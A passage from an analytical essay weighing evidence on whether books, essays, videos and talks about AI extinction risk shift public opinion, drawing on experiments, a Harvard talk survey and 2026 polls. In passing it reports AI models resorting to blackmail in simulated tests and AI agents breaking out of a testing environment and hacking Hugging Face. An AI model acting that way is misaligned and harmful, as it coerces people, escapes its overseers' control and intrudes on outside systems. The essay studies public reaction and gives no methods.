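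Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that a few pages cannot shift. His data fit that, but they would look much the same if the extracts had worked modestly. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. A rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

n ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the changes vary from person to person. If σ is 0.8 points and the effect is 0.28, as in the first headline study, a study needs about 130 readers per text. With 22, Field could reliably have detected only shifts of about 0.7 points or more, nearly a fifth of the scale.

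The 24 people who dropped out may also have skewed the result. If some left because the extract annoyed them, those who stayed were more receptive, and the true effect on experts would be even smaller.

One sceptical reader compared extrapolating "OOM-level improvements" (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or tenfold increase) to the way Kurzweil matches transistor counts to neurons. Another complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and said that anyone who could predict that way would be rich from the stock market. Their vocabulary suggests that they had read Aschenbrenner's passage. His full essay defends those trends over many pages, which readers of a five-minute extract don't see. An extract may therefore test a vivid scenario more fairly than a long argument, at least for readers who know enough to spot the missing steps.

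### Three articles in one sitting

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) assigned the longest reading in any of these trials. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they tested whether describing AI systems as if they were people, as writers on superintelligence constantly do, affects readers. Between January and May 2026 they gave packets of three articles, seven or eight pages in all, to Americans with no training in computer science. Participants took a short comprehension test after each article, and the researchers kept the 815 who got at least seven of nine answers right.

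Four packets were neutral explainers, two on large language models and two on systems that recommend films and products. Each subject had one version with human-like wording and one without. In a sentence about what nobody fully understands about language models, the human-like version had how they "think and make the decisions they do" where the other had "the mechanisms behind them". The pooled results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors. The result on the thirteenth was inconclusive.

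Hou and colleagues used the fifth packet to check that a single session could change anybody's mind, since otherwise the null result would mean little. They gave 100 people, 97 of whom passed the comprehension tests, extracts on the dangers of AI from three sources. The first was an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The second was a New York Times feature on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google and warned about his own work. The third was Anthropic's report on simulated office tests in which AI models, including its own Claude, resorted to blackmail.

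These readers did change their views. They thought less well of AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less. Hou and colleagues express the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

For the effect on society, the figure was 147,324. It measures how confident one can be that a change took place, not how large the change was. The average rating fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, or 10% of its width, and trust in safety testing fell by 0.32, or 8%. The paper's introduction calls the effect substantial, but both falls are smaller than the 0.5 points that the researchers treated as a small but meaningful effect when they set up their statistics.

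The published test compares each person before and after reading. It doesn't compare these readers with those who read neutral articles, although the data allow it. Among the neutral articles, the explainers on language models, pooled over both wordings, are the closest match in subject.

| Rating | Change after articles on dangers | Change after neutral articles on language models | Difference | Share of scale |
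|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.13 | −0.53 | 13% |
| Trust in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.22 | −0.54 | 14% |
| Fear of losing control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | +0.21 | 5% |

The last row shows why a comparison group is useful. Measured fear of losing control fell in every group, but it fell less among people who had just read about blackmail and extinction. Without the other groups, the drop would suggest that the warnings had calmed readers. Agreement fell because the researchers used different statements before and after, to avoid repetition. The early ones were mild, for example that people may rely too much on AI, while the later ones were extreme, for example that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off.

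The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much the warnings shifted views of AI's effect on society. Their readers happened to start with a more positive view (2.25) than readers of the neutral language-model articles (about 2.03), and an unusually high starting average tends to fall when measured again. Comparing only the ratings after reading gives a difference of 0.31, or 8% of the scale. Excluding people who failed the comprehension test adds a little more doubt, because 16% of those given the neutral articles failed it, compared with only 3% of those given the warnings.

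Demand effects could account for part of the shift, since participants answered the same question about AI and society before and after reading three alarming articles. But their views on whether AI will replace human work and on who is responsible for its mistakes did not change. People who only wanted to please the experimenters would probably have shown more alarm on those questions too, though they may have changed only the answers clearly related to the articles.

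The warnings may also have made people write about AI in more human terms when they described a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, and in their own appendix they define anything below 3 as inconclusive.

### Which messages move people

The choice of which danger to describe may matter more than the wording. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper attributes this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and not connecting stories about extinction to their own lives. This is consistent with the headline trials, where participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

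Moving people to act is a different aim from changing what they believe. A reader may think extinction is more likely after reading *AI 2027* and still do nothing, because no action seems to follow from that belief. That would be a success for an author who wanted to inform readers but not for one who wanted them to act.

Accounts of real events may persuade people more than forecasts do. The messaging firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which participants turned a dial while listening to show how convincing they found each passage. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that the first script brought in the AI company heads Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well and conservatives hardly at all. For the second round, the firm replaced them with a plain account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site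 where developers share AI models, and the script then sounded more like news than conjecture. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Engagious rewrote its messages between the rounds and had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the incident from that of the other changes. The result is still plausible, and it is a reason not to rely too heavily on trials from 2024. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about dangers that their participants could do little to check. A long-form account written now can cite things that AI systems have done, and a trial that used one might find a larger effect.

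Many people meet these accounts as video. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large randomised experiments on political messages. People were more inclined to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it, but video's advantage in persuading them was much smaller. If the same holds for AI, results for text should roughly predict the effect of a filmed explainer of the same length, and the film's main advantage would be that more people start it.

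### Length, prior knowledge and time

The trials can be lined up by the amount of reading.

| Trial | Reading | Comparison text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with opening lines | None | 3% to 7% of the scale on AI's capability to cause catastrophe |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Argument about music | Average estimate up 1.3 percentage points |
| Wilson | About three minutes | None | 79% reported more concern |
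| Field | Under five minutes | WIRED article | No significant change among experts |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | Neutral explainers | 5% to 14% of the scale on three questions about AI |

Excluding the pilot, which measured something else, the longest reading produced the largest shifts. This doesn't show that longer texts persuade more, because the rows differ in too many other ways. The packet contained three sources that supported one another, including a report of actual experiments, and its readers had to pass a test, which made them pay attention. They also answered different questions from the other readers. Trust in safety testing may be easier to change than an estimate of the chance of extinction, because few people have thought about safety testing before.

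The studies by Hou and colleagues and by Field differ in both text length and readers' prior knowledge, so either could explain their different results. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had studied computer science or taken a course on AI, gave the remaining novices a long text, and found a shift. Field accepted only people with experience of machine learning, gave them a short text, and found none. Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the explanation based on prior knowledge, since *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience members who knew most about the subject shifted least. However, the kind of knowledge may matter, because most of the experts who resisted the extracts knew AI systems well but not the theory of AI risk.

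Separating the effect of a text's length from that of the reader's expertise would take a trial that gives the same argument at several lengths to both novices and experts. A good trial would use a single account, such as *AI 2027*, as a headline, a one-page summary and the complete text, with a placebo of similar length on an unrelated subject. Nobody seems to have published one. At about 240 words a minute, Aschenbrenner's 50,000 words take three and a half hours to read, and researchers would have to pay participants for that time and check that they had done the reading. Some would give up, and those who finished would be the more interested ones, so the analysis would have to count everyone assigned the text, even those who didn't finish.

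How long any change lasts is just as uncertain. Hoes and Gilardi, Field, Wilson, and Hou and colleagues all measured opinions in the same session as the reading, and none of them questioned people again weeks later. A follow-up needs a larger sample if the effect fades, because halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a text shifts them by 0.25. The rule of thumb gives about 370 people per group. If half of the effect fades within a month, detecting the rest takes about 1,475 per group, before allowing for people who don't come back. A delay would also reduce demand effects, especially if the later questions came in an unrelated survey, because participants would be less likely to connect their answers with the text.

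The publishers of the most popular material don't know its effect either. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, which publishes advice on careers and AI risk, released a video based on *AI 2027* that has had 8.9 million views. ChanaMessinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, reports 1.4 million hours of viewing, which is about nine minutes per view, or 29% of the video. The team has no good data on who the viewers are or whether the video changes their behaviour. Nine minutes is longer than the reading in most of the experiments, but the average combines people who left in the first minute with people who saw the ending.

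Nearly all of this research concerns warnings. The only optimistic material in these trials was the set of headlines about AI's benefits, and no one seems to have tested an essay such as Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* or a sceptical book such as Hao's. The results so far give little help in predicting the effect of either. A reader of Hao might conclude that superintelligence is a sales pitch and worry less about it. But in the first headline study, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing ordinary harms. If the effect also works in reverse, a book about exploited workers and drained aquifers could make its readers more afraid of AI in general, including superintelligence.

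## Audiences observed outside experiments

Unlike participants in an experiment, people who buy a book about superintelligence or go to hear its author have chosen to do so. Researchers have questioned one such audience before and after an event.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

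Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked attendees for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to hold them back. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The first survey had 129 responses and the second had 113. They could match 89 people across both.

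The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each range counted at its midpoint. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares also describe as a rise from 50% to 70%, about three times the rise in the average. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so it always falls in one of the seven ranges and could not rise from 50% by less than 20 points. If 44 people had already been above 60%, one person moving from the 40–60% range to the next would have raised the median by 20 points and the average by 20 ÷ 89 ≈ 0.2 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

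Kestin and Soares also give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. It depends only on how many people moved in each direction:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The first part is the probability of the result if each person who changed had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up. The part after the division sign is the probability if up and down were equally likely. The 29 in 35 comes from the data, which makes the ratio as large as possible. The ratio is good evidence that more people moved up than down, but it would be the same if each had moved by only one point.

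People who knew less about the subject changed more:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people. The rest of the pattern is clearer, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might well have decided in hindsight that they had known only "a little", which would exaggerate the differences between the rows. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They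 may be right, but an hour with one speaker could also leave people more confident than they should be.

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. Of the 89 people, 73 knew at least a moderate amount about the argument, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average estimate of the risk was about three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development.

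No comparison group heard a talk on another subject, so the six-point rise may include a demand effect, especially with the argument's author in the room. Anonymous answers reduce this effect but don't remove it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk did not persuade them. If all 40 had stayed and kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points. Soares also has an interest in the result, as co-author of both the book and the study, though he and Kestin list most of these limits themselves. The study tested a short talk with a critical interviewer, whereas readers of the book get several hours of uninterrupted argument, so the book's effect could be larger or smaller.

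### How people say they met the subject

Organisers of courses and research programmes have also asked people who now work on AI safety what first drew them in. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pools several of these surveys. A commenter on the post offered to share privately the results of a 70-person survey on which arguments about AI risk had convinced people. Published counts of how often people name Wait But Why, *Superintelligence* or *AI 2027* are hard to find, so the common belief that one of them brought a generation into the field rests mainly on anecdotes.

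Such counts would suffer from recall bias, because people reconstruct their past and tend to remember a famous book better than a conversation with a friend. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, another survey, asked how many books, articles, podcasts and similar items respondents had consumed at different times. One respondent did not know when the total had passed 100 and ticked "201+" throughout. A former staff member of an organisation that supplied data for the pooled analysis could recall one of its results only as between 20% and 70%.

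The answer categories also overlap. Someone who first heard of superintelligence when Bostrom appeared on a podcast might answer "a podcast", "Bostrom" or "*Superintelligence*", and each answer would credit a different source.

Survivor bias is more serious. These surveys reach people who joined the field and miss everyone who read the same text and did nothing. Suppose that 400 people work on AI safety. Half of them name a blog post that a million people have read, and a tenth name a course that 1,000 people took. The share of each audience that joined is then:

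- blog post: 200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.02%
- course: 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

The post brought in five times as many people as the course, but the course was 200 times as likely to recruit any one person it reached. A survey of the 400 can show that the post brought in more people, but not that the course was more likely to recruit each person, or how many of the 200 who came through the post would have found the idea elsewhere a year later.

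People outside the field may have first encountered the idea of superintelligence in a film. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned *Terminator* and added, "People relate to that". One remark can't show how common this is, but a survey that offered only books and blogs as answers would miss him.

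### Reach and effect

According to the publishers' own figures, *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors in its first weeks, and the video that 80,000 Hours based on it has had 8.9 million views. A visitor may leave after one paragraph, and one person may account for several views. Book audiences are harder to measure because publishers rarely release sales figures and bestseller lists rank books without saying how many copies were sold.

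In May 2025 Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. Vance becomes president in the paper's scenario. But the administration did not adopt the paper's outlook. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation, saying the United States must keep its lead over China.

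Even a large audience is small beside a country. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If all 8.9 million views had come from different American adults, the video would have reached 3.3% of them. If a quarter of those viewers had then become concerned about AI for the first time, the national share of concerned people would have risen by

3.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

Most national polls could not detect a change that small. This estimate leaves out people who heard the argument second-hand from viewers or journalists. That indirect audience may be far larger than the direct one, but nobody has measured it.

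### What national polls found

The share of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The highest figure from autumn 2026 comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is probably right, but someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it.

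Polls get lower numbers when they ask how likely or how high the risk is. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers one by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, and *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (Blaze Media, 2026) covers one by Public First for Politico.

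| Poll, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| ABC and Washington Post, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May to June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

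The Politico poll questioned people online, and The Argument's covered registered voters, so the rows differ in more than question wording. Roser left polls of volunteers who sign up online out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew got 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

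All five surveys that Roser included found more people negative about AI than positive. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, but Pew then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have sounded less threatening. In an October poll, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also asked about the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

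The longest series on extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, but the decline does not show that his essay reassured anyone. Its readers were probably too few to affect a national sample, and the alarm that followed ChatGPT was fading.

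YouGov found more concern about AI in June 2025 than in March. *AI 2027* came out in April and may have contributed to the rise, but other events in those three months could also explain it.

### Why books and essays cannot take all the credit

Public attitudes to AI worsened before the most dramatic events of 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become more negative about the technology after two years of improving attitudes, with the largest change among young adults. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The survey took place in May. Two of the six accounts, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, came out during the two years of improvement.

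Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in people's day-to-day lives changed over a similar period. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55% expected more harm than good in March 2026, 11 points more than in April 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out between the two polls. But 70% of the same respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. People can oppose AI for those reasons without having heard of superintelligence. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also found growing concern among young adults in Pew's June survey, both about AI in general and about the jobs it might take.

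In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Other companies' agents also entered outside systems. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* (Indulgexpress) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown, and OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model over safety concerns.

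Politico's poll began five days after the resignation, and the Associated Press and NORC finished theirs within three weeks of it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from the same weeks. These polls therefore measured opinion at a peak of news coverage, and some of the concern may fade, as it did after 2023. Yet when Quinnipiac University Poll asked again in September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, slightly below the March figure. The break-ins and the resignation may have changed what people feared from AI more than how many disliked it.

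Politics also had an influence. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read the same books and reports of hacking. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and people often take their view of a new issue from politicians they trust. Readers of books about AI may also be more liberal than average, which would widen the gap.

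A person who has read *AI 2027* may see a break-in at Hugging Face as the first step of a familiar story, where someone else sees an ordinary hack. Such news may also lead worried people to buy books about superintelligence, so readers would look more worried than non-readers even if the books had changed nobody's mind.

Researchers could separate some of this with a panel survey that asked the same people every few months how worried they were and which accounts they had read. They would compare changes in worry between readers and non-readers, the same method that would test funded newsrooms. They would need at least two rounds of answers from before the readers read the accounts, to see whether those people were already growing more worried than the rest.

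### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three others who work on campaigns and AI policy, accepts that the danger is real but argues that such warnings do not win public support for regulation. It offers psychological explanations and applies them to two of the six accounts. People avoid thinking about death, which it connects to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they underestimate exponential growth, which it connects to *AI 2027*. The paper also cites internet searches for "AI extinction", which stayed extremely low through years of open letters and summits, and for "AI regulation", which were near zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in late August 2025.

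Their message test was narrower than the argument. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each respondent 15 sets of four. Respondents picked the messages they found most and least compelling in each set. Forcing people to choose gives a clear ranking, but some theme must come last even if all six would work. The test recorded which messages people preferred, not whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a representative.

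According to the abstract, existential risk ranked last "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The co-authors' focus groups also raised a problem for their preferred theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Jain's poll from early summer 2026 supports the argument better than the message test does. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, and about 4% who named AI without expecting extinction:

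- voters who thought extinction likely: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% named AI
- all other voters: 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% named AI

Both results are approximate because of rounding, but people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue. Jain's title says that they "don't care". They may just as well doubt that their vote can do anything about it. Theusch, the truck driver, said he had no way to control what happens.

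Respondents to the autumn polls also rated concrete dangers above extinction. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of many job losses, compared with 33% for extinction. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order, and found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

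Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the warnings did have some effect. In September, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In Britain, almost one in four adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, told the polling firm Opinium that warnings about a threat to humanity had made them use AI less or give it up, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. These are people's own reports of why they changed, which is also a weakness of Wilson's pilot, and usage records would be a better test. Using a chatbot less is also a private act, whereas Trippenbach and his colleagues asked about petitions and letters to politicians.

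The events of 2026 fit both sides because a break-in by an AI is a concrete harm and also the kind of event that the extinction accounts describe. Trippenbach and his co-authors assume that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. By that reasoning, warnings of losing control should persuade more people once examples exist, and the reactions of Engagious' focus groups to the Hugging Face incident are consistent with this. The argument may therefore have been right about the public in 2025 but less so a year later.

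This evidence also covers only mass opinion. Trippenbach and his co-authors accept that when voters rank an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, though only a small share of voters had named AI as a top issue that summer. An account that persuaded a few dozen legislators, advisers and AI researchers could matter a great deal without affecting a national poll. A survey asking congressional staff and AI company employees what they had read and when would be a better way to detect that influence, though recall bias would affect their answers too.
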